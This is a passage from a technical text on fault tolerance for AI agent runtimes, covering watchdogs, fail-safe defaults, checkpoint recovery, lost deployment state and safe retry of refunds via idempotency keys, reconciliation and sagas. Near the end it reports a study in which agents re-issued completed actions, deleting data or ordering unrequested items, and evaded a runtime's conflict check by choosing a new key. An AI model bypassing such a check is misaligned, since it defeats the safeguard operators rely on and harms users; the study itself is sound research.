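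Suppose each watchdog misses 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. That is one fault in 10,000. But some misses have a common cause, such as a network failure that cuts off both watchdogs. Let m be the share of faults that each one misses, and β the share of those misses that affect both together. The probability that both miss a fault is then

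βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With m = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second about 0.008%. Together the watchdogs miss about 11 faults in 10,000, nearly all from the shared cause. If they were independent, they would miss one in 10,000.

A third watchdog would hardly help if the same causes affected it too, lowering the total failure probability only from about 0.108% to 0.1%. Halving β to 5% would lower it to about 0.06% with just two watchdogs. It is therefore better to make two watchdogs more different than to add another of the same kind. For example, one could check heartbeats while running in another company's data centre, and the other could read the order database to see whether tickets are being closed.

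β is hard to estimate because two watchdogs rarely fail together often enough to measure it. IEC (2010) includes a method for calculating the effect of common-cause failures in hardware. Agent operators can at least list everything that both watchdogs depend on, such as the same cloud account, alert service or model provider. Barr describes an extreme example in which the throttle control and all five fail-safe modes depended on one task, Task X.

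### Where the chain ends

A watchdog that monitors another watchdog can also fail, so it seems to need a third, and so on without end. Each new level adds false alarms and maintenance, while the benefit shrinks quickly. Once most of the remaining risk comes from causes that can disable several levels at once, another level removes very little of it.

One way to end the chain is with something much simpler than the agent. arc42 recommends that a monitor be simpler and more reliable than the program it monitors. A countdown chip has few parts and no software updates, and engineers can test almost everything it does, which is not possible with an agent. The chip can still fail, but less often and in fewer ways. Even Gas Town's chain, which uses AI agents as watchers, starts with an ordinary program.

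The other way is to choose a default that is safe when signals stop. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them without anything having to detect the leak. Similarly, a small gateway program could pass the ticket agent's refunds to the bank only if it has received a signal from the watchdog within the last ten minutes. Refunds then stop if the watchdog fails, its machine loses power or the network goes down. Leases work on the same principle.

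This also makes a watchdog failure easy to detect, because staff soon notice that no refunds are going through. However, a watchdog failure now interrupts a healthy agent. If that happens once a year and lasts eight hours, refunds are unavailable for about 0.09% of the time, which is acceptable for a support desk. A car on a motorway has no such safe default, since a sudden loss of power can be dangerous too. Barr criticised Toyota's monitor chip for stalling the engine when, in his view, a quick restart of the computer would have been safer.

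The gateway can also fail by passing refunds without a fresh signal. Staff can check for this by withholding the signal once a week and submitting a test refund, which the gateway should refuse.

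## Can a restarted agent safely continue?

A restarted agent can safely continue if it recovers all the state its next step depends on and that state still matches the outside world. Many agent systems fail to recover the state they need because they save too little or lose what they saved. No checkpoint can guarantee that the state still matches, because orders, accounts and people's decisions keep changing after the runtime saves it.

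Suppose the ticket agent has worked for three hours when its machine fails. It has read a long customer history, drafted forty replies in a folder and started a small local database to compare orders. Without a checkpoint, the new copy would have to redo all of it. How much a checkpoint helps depends on its recovery boundary, which is the part of the state it restores, because restoring the checkpoint leaves everything outside that boundary as it is.

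In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 agent systems and found three common boundaries. The widest covers a whole sandbox, a closed-off environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent can run commands.

| Boundary | Examples | Restores | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, CrewAI | Messages, results, finished and pending steps | Files, running programs, outside services |
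| Workspace files | Cline, Hermes | Files in the project folder, sometimes with the conversation | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere, outside services |
| Whole sandbox | E2B, Crab, DeltaBox | All files in the sandbox and the memory of its running programs | Records kept outside the sandbox, outside services |

### Framework state

LangGraph and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. A LangGraph agent is a graph whose nodes call a model or a tool. LangGraph runs the nodes in batches and, if the developer has turned saving on, stores the messages, results and pending steps after each batch. After a crash, the agent continues from the last saved batch and runs the later nodes again. CrewAI saves after each finished task by default, so an agent that crashes 40 minutes into a 45-minute task loses those 40 minutes of work.

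Developers also need to know whether steps that finished before the crash will run again. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found three incompatible answers in the documentation of three frameworks. CrewAI promises not to repeat completed work. LlamaIndex Workflows warns that a step may start over and tells developers to make its earlier part safe to repeat. LangGraph saves the results of completed nodes so they needn't run again.

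Khan tested these promises with small programs that used no language model, and counted in a separate log how often each step ran. LangGraph behaved as promised when a run paused for a person and then continued. But when Khan killed the process just after LangGraph had saved the result of a finished step, that step ran again when the run resumed. CrewAI also repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. Another framework, pydantic-graph, couldn't resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step.

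The tests covered particular versions from July 2026 and don't show how often these faults occur in practice. They do show that a developer can't rely on the documentation alone. A repeated refund costs money, while a repeated order lookup wastes a few seconds.

### Workspace files

Cline, a coding agent built into a code editor, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent, save copies of the files they work on in a hidden store based on Git, a version-control system. Cline saves after each file change or terminal command. Hermes saves before it writes a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive, at most once per folder in each turn of the conversation.

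These checkpoints can have gaps even within the project folder. Hermes skips any file larger than 10 megabytes and keeps only 20 checkpoints per project by default. If an agent damages a 12-megabyte customer list, restoring a checkpoint won't repair it.

The files also have to match the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes restores the chosen files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. If the user goes back five turns, the agent can still read four turns in which it made changes that are no longer in the files, and it may try to build on those changes.

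### Whole sandboxes

E2B, which hosts sandboxes, offers snapshots that include all files and the memory of running programs. The developer chooses when to take a snapshot, and a restored agent starts in a new sandbox created from it.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why files and memory have to be restored together. If only the files are restored to an earlier state, a running program's memory still holds contents that no longer exist on disk. Restoring only the program leaves it working with files that have changed since its state was saved.

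In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when recovery restores only part of the state. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed without a fault, caused one crash at a random point in each, and restored different amounts of state. They ran the experiment once with a live model and once by replaying the recorded actions.

| What recovery restored | Tasks solved, live model | Tasks solved, recorded actions |
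|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 28% | 6% |
| Conversation and files | 34% | 48% |

A live model can notice that something is missing and repair it, which is probably why it did better than the recording when it had only the conversation. Its repairs can also do harm. With the files restored, the live model solved fewer tasks than the recording. Restarting each task from the beginning preserved correctness but took about 1.55 times as long with the live model.

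How much has to be restored depends on the task. In a larger test by the same researchers, restoring the conversation and files was enough for every code-repair task, because only the final change to the code counted. It was enough for only 28% of command-line tasks with one agent and 42% with another, because those tasks could also depend on programs that were still running. The ticket agent could probably continue with just its conversation and draft folder restored, if it also restarted its local database.

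Saving everything after every step is slow. Wu, Chang and colleagues needed 47 seconds to save 64 programs at once, each with a gigabyte of memory. Their system, Crab, avoids most of this work by checking after each turn what has changed. More than 75% of turns left nothing new that recovery would need, for instance because the agent had only read a file. Crab saves the changes from the other turns while the agent waits for the model's next reply. With one crash per task, Crab recovered every task correctly, and the runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without a crash.

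Dong and colleagues found that a typical step changed about 12% of a sandbox's memory and 0.005% of its files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. Saving took about 11 milliseconds and restoring about 2, compared with 1,072 and 425 for E2B under the same workload. At these speeds, a runtime can save at nearly every step and lose little work in a crash. Like DeltaBox, *Planarian* (2026) combines saved processes with file snapshots.

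Checkpoints at fixed intervals are simpler. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save a checkpoint every three turns and restore the last one when it retries a crashed test. This works only with agents written to support it.

Crab's perfect score applies to tasks whose important state was all inside the sandbox. If the ticket agent has changed a customer record in the company's database, restoring its sandbox won't change the record back.

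### Why a repeated step may turn out differently

After a restore, the runtime must rerun the steps that followed the checkpoint. An ordinary program usually behaves the same way when given the same input. An agent may not, because a model's output is partly random and a tool may return newer data. The fault-diagnosis tests showed that an agent's behavior can vary even with the model at its most repeatable setting.

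Small differences add up over several steps. Let q be the probability that a repeated step leads to a different decision, and k the number of steps to repeat. If the steps are independent, the chance that the agent follows its original path is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If the agent has a 5% chance of diverging at each step (q = 5%), it has about a 60% chance of following the same path over ten steps and about a 90% chance over two. Frequent checkpoints leave fewer steps to repeat, which makes recovery more predictable as well as faster.

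A restarted agent can make a different decision that is reasonable on its own but conflicts with the effects of what it did before the crash. Suppose that before the crash the ticket agent decided that a parcel was lost and ordered a replacement. After the restore, it reads the same ticket and offers a refund. The customer now gets both a replacement and a refund, when either alone would have been reasonable.

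According to Wu, Li and colleagues, such differences are more likely when the checkpoint doesn't specify the order of the work, what counts as a correct result, or which software and data the agent was using. Saving a short plan with these details leaves the model fewer choices to make again.

A runtime can also save the model's replies and reuse them. Crab needs this because it often restores files that are newer than the agent's memory. The agent then repeats requests it has already made, and Crab answers them from its log, without running the actions again, until the agent has caught up. This doesn't help with a reply the runtime hadn't saved, such as one that was still arriving when the machine failed.

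### State that a deployment throws away

A checkpoint is useful only if it survives the crash or restart that the agent has to recover from. Companies usually run agents in containers, which are packages that hold a program together with the files it needs. Platforms such as Docker and Kubernetes start, stop and replace containers, and their designers treat each container as disposable. An agent may keep conversations for weeks or wait days for a person's approval, so its developer has to store its state safely outside the container.

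*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) studied this problem in agents built with LangGraph. It compared LangGraph's documentation with that of Docker, Docker Compose (a tool for running several containers together) and Kubernetes to find places where normal platform behaviour could break something the agent needs. A language model proposed 45 such conflicts. The researchers checked each against the quoted documentation, kept 34 and merged them into 14 "operational contracts", each a guarantee that the deployment must provide when a certain event happens, such as a restart.

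They then examined 433 published agent systems, selected from Python projects on GitHub with at least 10 stars, and used the code and configuration files to judge whether each system broke each contract. At least one contract applied to 327 systems (75.5%). The last column below counts only systems whose files were clear enough to judge.

| The deployment must ensure that | Systems it applies to | Broken |
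|---|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 265 | 99 of 265 (37.4%) |
| Saved state survives replacement of the container | 265 | 110 of 265 (41.5%) |
| All copies of the agent use the same state | 19 | 3 of 19 |
| The database is ready before setup begins | 46 | 6 of 42 |
| A stop allows enough time for running work to finish | 27 | 8 of 8 |
| The stop signal reaches the agent | 15 | 3 of 15 |
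| The agent saves progress during a run | 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Repeated actions do no harm | 87 | Needs a test |
| Interrupted runs resume | 61 | Needs a test |
| The server restarts after a crash | 11 | 6 of 7 |
| An update leaves a worker running | 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The memory limit is enough for all simultaneous runs | 53 | Needs a test |
| Rented resources are released even after a kill | 22 | 14 of 22 |
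| Users can reconnect to an interrupted answer | 155 | Needs a test |

The first two rows cover the 265 systems that need durable state, meaning conversations, paused runs or memories that must outlast a single request. A restart clears the program's memory but keeps the container's files, while replacing the container discards the files too, so 11 systems keep their state through a restart but lose it in a replacement. Of the 99 systems that lose their state on a restart, 77 have no permanent storage. The other 22 have it but don't write the agent's state to it.

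The researchers found no broken contracts in the files of only 134 of the 265 systems, about half. For 85 of these, they couldn't judge at least one applicable contract from the files, so the number of fully sound systems is probably lower than 134.

An agent's saved state can survive a restart without the agent resuming its work. Of the 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 had no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run, including 28 whose saved state would have survived a restart. After a restart, an agent in one of those 28 systems may still have a complete record of the ticket it was handling, but it won't finish the ticket unless somebody starts the work again.

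### Paused runs and short stops

Some agents pause until a person has answered a question or approved an action. Mastouri and colleagues could assess 56 such systems, and found that 23 (41%) would lose the paused run on a restart. If the ticket agent were one of them, it would lose a refund request from midnight when the watchdog restarted the runtime at 3:10, and staff would find nothing to approve in the morning.

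Paused runs are especially exposed to restarts because they last so long. An agent that takes two minutes per ticket will seldom be mid-ticket when its container restarts, but a request that waits from Friday evening to Monday morning will be lost in any restart over the weekend. A watchdog may even cause that restart by misclassifying the wait as a stall.

Planned stops can interrupt work too. When an operator stops a container, Docker sends the program a signal, waits ten seconds by default, and then kills it. LangGraph's production server responds to the signal by draining, which means it accepts no new work and lets current runs finish. It allows up to 180 seconds for this, but by default Docker kills it after ten. All eight production-server deployments that Mastouri and colleagues could judge had left Docker's default unchanged.

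The length of the stop period matters when runs are long. Suppose a ticket takes five minutes and the agent is told to stop at a random moment during the work. Its chance of finishing within 10 seconds is 10/300, or about 3%. The chance rises to 10% with the Kubernetes default of 30 seconds and to 60% with 180 seconds. Two runs in five would still be interrupted at 180 seconds, so an agent needs both a long enough stop period and a checkpoint from which it can resume.

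Some systems never start draining. Docker sends the stop signal only to the first process in the container. If that process is a start-up script that doesn't pass the signal on, the agent keeps working until Docker kills it. Three of the 15 systems this contract applied to had this fault.

### Testing the predictions

Configuration files don't show everything that happens when a system runs, so Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and triggered seven kinds of event: a restart, a container replacement, a kill, a normal stop, a forced re-creation of the container, a crash of the server process and a cold start. They fixed their predictions beforehand and kept each system's published configuration, except for the settings that connected it to a model.

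All 12 systems used the same model through a recording program. This program could delay a reply for up to 60 seconds, so that the researchers could make sure the event happened in the middle of a run. To test a conversation, they fed a stored one into the agent, caused the event and then asked a question that depended on the earlier messages. If those messages no longer reached the model, the system had lost them. They repeated each event three times.

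Of the 16 predicted violations, 14 caused a failure. All seven predictions of success that could be scored were correct. In the other two cases, the system had a safeguard that its published files didn't show, for example a packaged server that kept retrying the database until it was ready.

Two of the systems kept every conversation through a restart but lost them all when the container was replaced. Another still had the finished steps of an interrupted run in storage, but the run stayed marked "in progress" and nothing resumed it. A better-equipped system resumed its interrupted run within 30 seconds.

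The consequences weren't always permanent. In four of the 14 confirmed violations, all on LangGraph's production server, the interrupted runs resumed and finished 10 to 221 seconds after the interruption, but the server repeated the step that had been in progress.

The experiment is good evidence that the researchers read the files reliably. It doesn't show how common the failures are, because the researchers chose the 12 systems to cover as many contracts as possible and tested each contract on only one to five of them. The figures for the 433 systems describe public LangGraph projects. A bank's private system may be better prepared, and other frameworks may have different gaps.

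Mastouri and colleagues found 122 repairs for these problems in public project histories, and about two-thirds fully fixed the fault. The largest group, with 23 repairs, dealt with interrupted runs, but eight of those only reported the interruption and didn't resume the run. Of 13 repairs meant to let running work finish, 11 added code for this but left the ten-second limit in place, so the platform could still kill the agent before that code finished.

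### When restored facts no longer fit together

Even a checkpoint that survives and restores perfectly can leave the agent unable to tell whether it has already acted. Suppose a staff member approves a refund at 2:00 and the runtime saves a checkpoint. At 2:01 the agent pays the refund, and at 2:02 its machine fails before the runtime has saved again.

| Moment | Agent's record | Bank's record |
|---|---|---|
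| 2:00, checkpoint | Approved, not paid | Not paid |
| 2:01, payment | Paid | Paid |
| 2:05, after the restore | Approved, not paid | Paid |

Restoring the checkpoint leaves the agent with an unused approval for a refund that the bank has already paid. The approval is genuine and the checkpoint is undamaged, but this combination would never have occurred without the restore. If the agent continues, it may pay the refund again.

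Wu, Li and colleagues call the missing property execution continuity. The facts, decisions and assumptions that an agent carries across a recovery have to fit a history that could have happened without the recovery. They describe the state after a restore as a combination of three parts, which in simplified form is

X = (S at t₁, R, W at t₂)

Here S is the state inside the recovery boundary, which a restore returns to what it was at the checkpoint, t₁. R is the rest of the agent's state, which may be newer, older or empty. W is the outside world, which the restore leaves as it is at t₂, the time of the restore. A wider boundary moves more of R into S, but it never includes W.

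A restart can break continuity in two ways. The restored state may combine things that could not occur together in an uninterrupted run, such as a "tests passed" note and files that nobody has tested. Or each part of the state may be plausible, but the agent can now take a step that an uninterrupted run would not have allowed, such as using a single approval twice.

Wu, Li and colleagues divide the causes into five classes:

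- *Missing state.* The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, an agent checks a configuration file and records that it is valid, but the file is in a temporary folder outside the checkpoint. After a crash, the folder returns in its original form and the record survives, so the agent may use a file it never checked.
- *Mismatched state.* The checkpoint includes both parts, but they come from different times. An agent repairs a file and tests it. If recovery then restores the conversation from after the test and the file from before the repair, the agent may submit the faulty version.
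- *Outdated outside facts.* An agent saves a list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, and the restored agent sends that person the next document.
- *A different replay.* An agent runs a random selection of tests, one of which finds a defect. It crashes before saving the result, and the repeated run selects other tests and misses the defect.
- *Unrecorded outside effects.* The agent changes something outside its boundary, and the restore removes its record of the change. The refund belongs here.

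### How often the five failures occur

Wu, Li and colleagues measured these failures by running 347 tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. The tasks involved command lines, databases and a simulated household. After each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and, where necessary, reran the steps that followed it. For each kind of failure, the table shows the share of each system's runs in which it occurred, calculated from their counts.

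| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
| Mismatched state | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Outdated outside facts | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Different replay | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 68% |
| Unrecorded outside effects | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2% |

The problems mostly depended on what each system saves. LangGraph and CrewAI don't save workspace files, so nearly every run was missing something, but the state they did save was consistent. Hermes and Cline also save files, but these often came from a different time than the conversation. E2B's snapshots avoided both problems because they capture everything in the sandbox at once, but they didn't prevent replays from differing or facts from being outdated.

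CrewAI had no outdated facts because its checkpoints came at the start of a task, before the agent had learned anything from outside, so its zero in the table isn't a sign of quality. The low figures in the last row are also misleading for an agent that pays refunds, because few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services that the agents could forget.

The researchers counted a mismatch if the affected information could change the outcome of the task, whether or not it caused any harm, so these percentages aren't the chance that a restart causes damage. They also restored random checkpoints, while a supervisor normally uses the latest, which leaves less time for anything to diverge. The systems saved at different points too, and the researchers had set E2B to save after every tool call. The table is therefore better evidence of which failures each boundary allows than of which system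 is safest. Wu, Li and colleagues also showed that attackers can provoke some of these failures.

### What to recheck before resuming

The new copy of an agent should start without permission to change anything. It can then compare its restored state with the current situation before its first real action. The failures above suggest six checks:

1. *The checkpoint is complete and readable.* Khan found that LangGraph can save data of the wrong type without reporting an error. A runtime should reject such a checkpoint and use an older one. Crab marks a checkpoint as usable only once all its parts are in place.
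2. *Its parts belong together.* If the runtime gives the conversation and the files the same number each time it saves them, it can refuse to combine number 12 of one with number 9 of the other.
3. *The necessary programs and connections work.* The ticket agent's local database may have stopped along with the old machine, even though the conversation contains a message that it is running.
4. *Earlier test results still apply.* When an agent tests a file, it can store the file's hash. If the hash has changed after the restore, the agent has to test the file again.
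5. *Outside facts are current.* The agent should look up again the order status, the customer's account and anything else its next action depends on.
6. *The outcome of the last action is known.* If the log shows that a refund started but not that it finished, the runtime has to ask the bank before it does anything else with that ticket.

A checkpoint's record of people's decisions may also be out of date, since an approval may have been used or withdrawn, or a stop order may have arrived, after the checkpoint was saved.

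Vague saved notes make some checks impossible. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the study's runs whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. For example, the ticket agent might note that an order "is now within the return period". After a restore two days later, the note may be false, but its wording gives no sign of that. "Return period ends on 14 October" remains correct, and a simple program can compare it with today's date.

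A restarted agent has to recheck only some of what it has learned. For the refund, it needs to know whether the bank has paid, whether the approval is still valid and whether the amount still matches the order. Looking these up adds seconds to a restart that takes minutes. If one answer is missing, the runtime can hold that ticket for a person and continue with the others. But if the parts of the checkpoint don't match each other, the whole agent should wait in its safe state, because any of its tickets could be affected.

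A check can also become outdated before the agent acts on it, just as a lease can expire between the check and the write. The outside system can reject actions based on outdated checks if it compares versions itself. For instance, the agent could send the customer record's version number with its address change, and the database would refuse the change if someone had edited the record since the agent read it.

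Wu, Li and colleagues found that none of the systems they reviewed had a general mechanism for rechecking outside facts after a restore. Developers have to build these checks for each agent, and the checks can miss a dependency that nobody thought to record. The researchers measured the failures but didn't test how many of them such checks would prevent.

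## What happens to actions already taken?

After a restart, an agent often can't tell whether its last action took effect. Suppose the ticket agent asks the bank to refund $80 and crashes before the reply arrives. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have paid and only the reply went missing. In both cases the new copy finds a request without an answer, and it has three options:

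| Option | If the bank has paid | If the bank hasn't paid |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The customer gets two refunds | Correct |
| Assume success | Correct | The customer gets nothing, and the ticket shows a refund |
| Stop | The ticket waits for a person for no reason | The customer waits until a person checks |

An agent that stops whenever a reply is lost never pays the wrong amount, but it needs a person to step in after every network fault. To continue safely on its own, it has to make repeating the request harmless or find out whether the first request was carried out.

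### Recording the intent first

Databases have long recorded each change before making it, a method called write-ahead logging. Joshi's Crewroom does the same for tool calls with side effects. For the refund, the record would contain the customer, the amount, the approval and an identifier for the action.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, uses such records to sort interrupted actions into three cases:

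- Without an intent record, the action never began.
- If there is a record but the runtime can show that it hadn't started sending the request, it cancels the record and releases anything it had reserved for the action.
- If sending may have begun, the outcome is unknown until evidence from the outside service settles it.

A missing response, a timeout or a dead process is not evidence that an action didn't happen. The records narrow the uncertainty to a few actions, but they can't show whether, for example, a bank made a payment.

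### Making a repeat harmless

A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. "Set the address to 5 Mill Lane" is idempotent by nature, while "pay $80" is not. Even the address change is only safe to repeat soon afterwards, because a late repeat could overwrite a correction staff have made since.

For payments, the bank has to recognise a repeated request. The runtime gives each action an identifier, called an idempotency key, saves it in the intent record and sends it with every attempt. The bank stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the bank returns the stored result without paying a second time, so the agent can retry whether or not the first request succeeded.

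This depends on three conditions. The new copy of the agent has to reuse the old key. The bank has to save the key and make the payment as one indivisible step, because otherwise a crash could leave one done without the other. The bank also has to keep the key long enough. If it deletes keys after a day, a refund that the agent sends on Friday evening and repeats on Monday goes out twice.

### Why "exactly once" needs the bank's cooperation

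Suppose the bank ignores keys. The runtime could mark the refund as done before it sends the request, which guarantees that the refund happens at most once, but a crash between the two steps would leave the customer without a refund. If it marks the refund as done afterwards and retries after a crash, the refund happens at least once, but a crash between the steps leads to a second refund. More logging on the agent's side can't provide both guarantees, because the log and the payment are on different machines and a crash can always happen after one is updated and before the other. "Exactly once" requires an agent that keeps trying and a bank that ignores repeated requests.

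The phrase is also ambiguous. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that it can refer to the delivery of messages, the consistency of records or the exact replay of a program. The paper claims only that each payment settles at most once at its own gateway.

*Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several machines, was tested on a six-step task in which the agent's process crashed just after an outside service had saved the third step and before the agent had recorded it. With a journal and a service that recognised repeated keys, six runs produced 36 effects, one per step. Six other runs relied on a setting that declared the service able to reconcile, although the service ignored keys. Those runs produced 42 effects, including six duplicates. The final output was correct in every run, so a test that checked only the output would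 have missed the duplicates.

### Asking what happened

Reconciliation means querying the outside system after a crash to find out whether an interrupted action took effect. For a refund, the runtime sends the bank the refund's key, and the bank replies that it has paid, that it hasn't, or that it can't tell. If the bank can't tell, the refund's status remains unknown.

Even if the bank answers "not paid", that can become wrong a moment later if the original request was delayed in the network and arrives after the answer. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* cites a study of several runtimes which found that checking alone doesn't prevent a double payment in this case. Resending the request with the same key does, because the bank pays for whichever request arrives first and ignores the other.

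### A test of the separate safeguards

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tried to measure what these safeguards contribute. Two language models had proposed the actions in advance, so no model ran during the trials. There were 96 saved replies from 24 constructed cases, and the actions were to add an alert, update a ticket or move a case to a new state. The target was a small database, with its own record of every effect as the oracle, separate from the runtime's ledger of actions. Xu injected ten classes of fault, which would affect the refund as follows:

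| Fault | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated permission | The approval has expired |
| Crash after the runtime reserves the action | The ledger lists the refund, but no request has gone out |
| Crash in progress, before the effect | The ledger shows the refund as in progress, but the bank hasn't paid |
| Lost or delayed reply | The bank has paid, but the agent hears nothing |
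| Crash after the effect | The bank has paid, but the ledger doesn't show it |
| Error in saving evidence | The runtime can't store its proof of the result |
| Error in completing the ledger entry | The runtime can't mark the refund as done |
| Pause, resumption or stop | Someone pauses the agent partway through |
| Replay | The same request arrives twice |
| Tampering | Someone edits the saved evidence |

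Xu compared four configurations of the runtime in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, 4,000 of them without faults. The table shows how often an effect occurred more than once after a crash or a replay, and the speed in fault-free trials on Linux. Effects were repeated equally often on both systems.

| Configuration | Repeated effects | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 117 of 200 | 319 |
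| Refuses actions without valid permission | 117 of 200 | 319 |
| Same, with permissions and an ordinary log saved to disk | 117 of 200 | 163 |
| Full: permission check, ledger, idempotent target, reconciliation, sealed evidence | 0 of 200 | 42 |

An ordinary log did not change the number of repeated actions. The permission check blocked all 100 unauthorised actions with no measurable slowdown, while the runtime without safeguards carried out every one.

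Xu then ran three ablations, which are tests that remove part of the full configuration to find out what that part does. The first removed four ledger functions: the reservation, the "in progress" mark, the completion record and the check that stops a repeated request before it leaves. The target still recognised repeated keys, so no effect occurred twice. But in all 170 relevant trials the target had carried out an action for which the runtime had no final record, and recovery succeeded in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full configuration. Xu removed all four functions together, so this test can't establish which of them matters most.

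The second ablation kept the ledger and the idempotent target but removed reconciliation. Again there were no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, the runtime couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A customer owed a refund would get only one, but the agent couldn't close the ticket or give the customer a reliable answer.

The third ablation removed the seals that protect the saved evidence. The full configuration detected all 89 confirmed cases of tampering, and the version without seals detected none. The seals had no effect on duplicates.

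In the original trials, Xu couldn't verify that the lost or delayed replies had occurred as planned, so the counts above exclude these results. In later trials with better records, each simpler configuration produced duplicates in 66 of 100 trials, and the full one produced none. The 34 trials without duplicates all involved moving a case from one state to another. The target accepted such a move only if the case was in the expected starting state, so it rejected the repeat even without a key. A bank could similarly refuse a refund for an order it has already refunded.

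The full configuration ran at about one-seventh the speed of the runtime without safeguards. On Windows, it added about 91 milliseconds to a typical action and more than a second to the slowest ones. This delay would hardly matter for a ticket agent that spends minutes on each ticket, but it would for a system that makes hundreds of small changes a second.

The other drawback is lower availability, because the full configuration doesn't mark an action as done until it has saved the evidence. When Xu made evidence saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. At least some of them had taken effect exactly once, so the runtime left correct actions unresolved because it lacked proof. An operator has to decide in advance whether an agent should stop when evidence can't be saved or continue without it.

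The study is an unreviewed preprint, published without its code or data. Its only author also built the runtime, the target and the oracle. The 96 replies contained only 42 distinct actions, which the trials reused many times, so the results are far less certain than they would be with thousands of independent cases. Running the same program on two operating systems shows that it behaves consistently, but doesn't confirm the results independently. Some differences between configurations were built in, because the simpler ones had no way to recover. The experiment is best understood as a check that the safeguards do what their design implies, and it can't show how often real services fail in these ways.

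### When the agent rewrites the action

Keys work only if a repeated action carries the same key, but an agent may phrase the action differently the second time. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which agents write short programs to shop or send messages. If a program fails halfway, its earlier actions have already taken effect. In about 71% of 1,897 suspected cases, the agent rewrote the program and issued those actions again.

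They replayed a sample of 200 cases and compared the databases before and after. Of the 143 confirmed cases they could judge, 30 led to harm that remained at the end of the run, or about one in four after adjusting for how they drew the sample. Twenty of the 30 duplicated something, four deleted a user's data, and six did something new and wrong, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. An idempotency key cannot prevent a wrong action the first time it happens.

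In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov let the model choose the key. This didn't measurably reduce the harm, because the model gave the repeated action a new key. Even when the runtime reported a conflict with completed work, the model got around it by choosing another key.

The alternative is to calculate the key from the request's content. On the recorded runs, this would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases. In 30 cases, it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as adding the same product again after emptying a shopping cart. A runtime that blocked every match would have blocked these required actions too.

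The sample came mostly from one small model and one shopping app, so the rate of one in four may not hold elsewhere. But the problem with content keys also applies to the ticket agent. Two legitimate $20 refunds to the same customer could get the same key, while one refund requested twice with differently worded reasons would get two keys. The runtime could instead derive the key from the staff member's approval number, which stays the same when the model rewrites the request and differs for a second refund. This works only for actions that have such a number.

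### Compensation and sagas

Sometimes the action succeeded but the rest of the task failed, so somebody has to reverse it. A compensation is a new action that counteracts an earlier one, such as cancelling a booking. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long task divided into steps that each have a compensation. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the steps, C₁ and C₂ are the compensations for the first two, and T₃ fails, the sequence is

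T₁, T₂, T₃ (fails), C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied the pattern to groups of agents. In its example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne and another hotel. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the Berlin hotel, then the flight, and plans again.

A compensation doesn't undo every effect of the original action. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, and someone else may have acted on the booking while it existed. Reconciliation has to come before compensation, to establish which steps took effect. If the reply to the train booking got lost, cancelling only the hotel and flight could leave the traveller with a train ticket. Compensations need idempotency keys too, because the runtime can crash while cancelling.

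SagaLLM relies on a language model to plan the task and find the compensations. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this into ordinary code. RAC logs every tool call. After a failure, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then looks for another tool. If neither helps, it compensates for all completed steps in reverse order. Developers can specify which action reverses another, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, a model has to find the match.

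The researchers compared the systems on three tasks with faults that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and ran each task three times:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told to undo failures | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily, and retrying helps | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines fail permanently, and the agent must leave no trace | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
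| The third of three flight bookings fails, and the agent must cancel the first two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

A more capable model, GPT-5.4, didn't help with the last task, which all four systems then failed three times out of three.

RAC often used far fewer tokens than SagaLLM on planning problems. In one about a family dinner, SagaLLM used 238,000 tokens and made 137 compensations on average, many of them unnecessary, while RAC used 9,000 tokens. On a set of telecom support tasks, however, RAC used 176,000 tokens and SagaLLM used 100,000.

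Three runs per task are too few to rank the systems. Perera and colleagues also couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to work, so they tested their own repaired version. RAC solved the dinner problem in three of three runs in one of their tables but in one of three in another, apparently with the same model.

### Holding actions back

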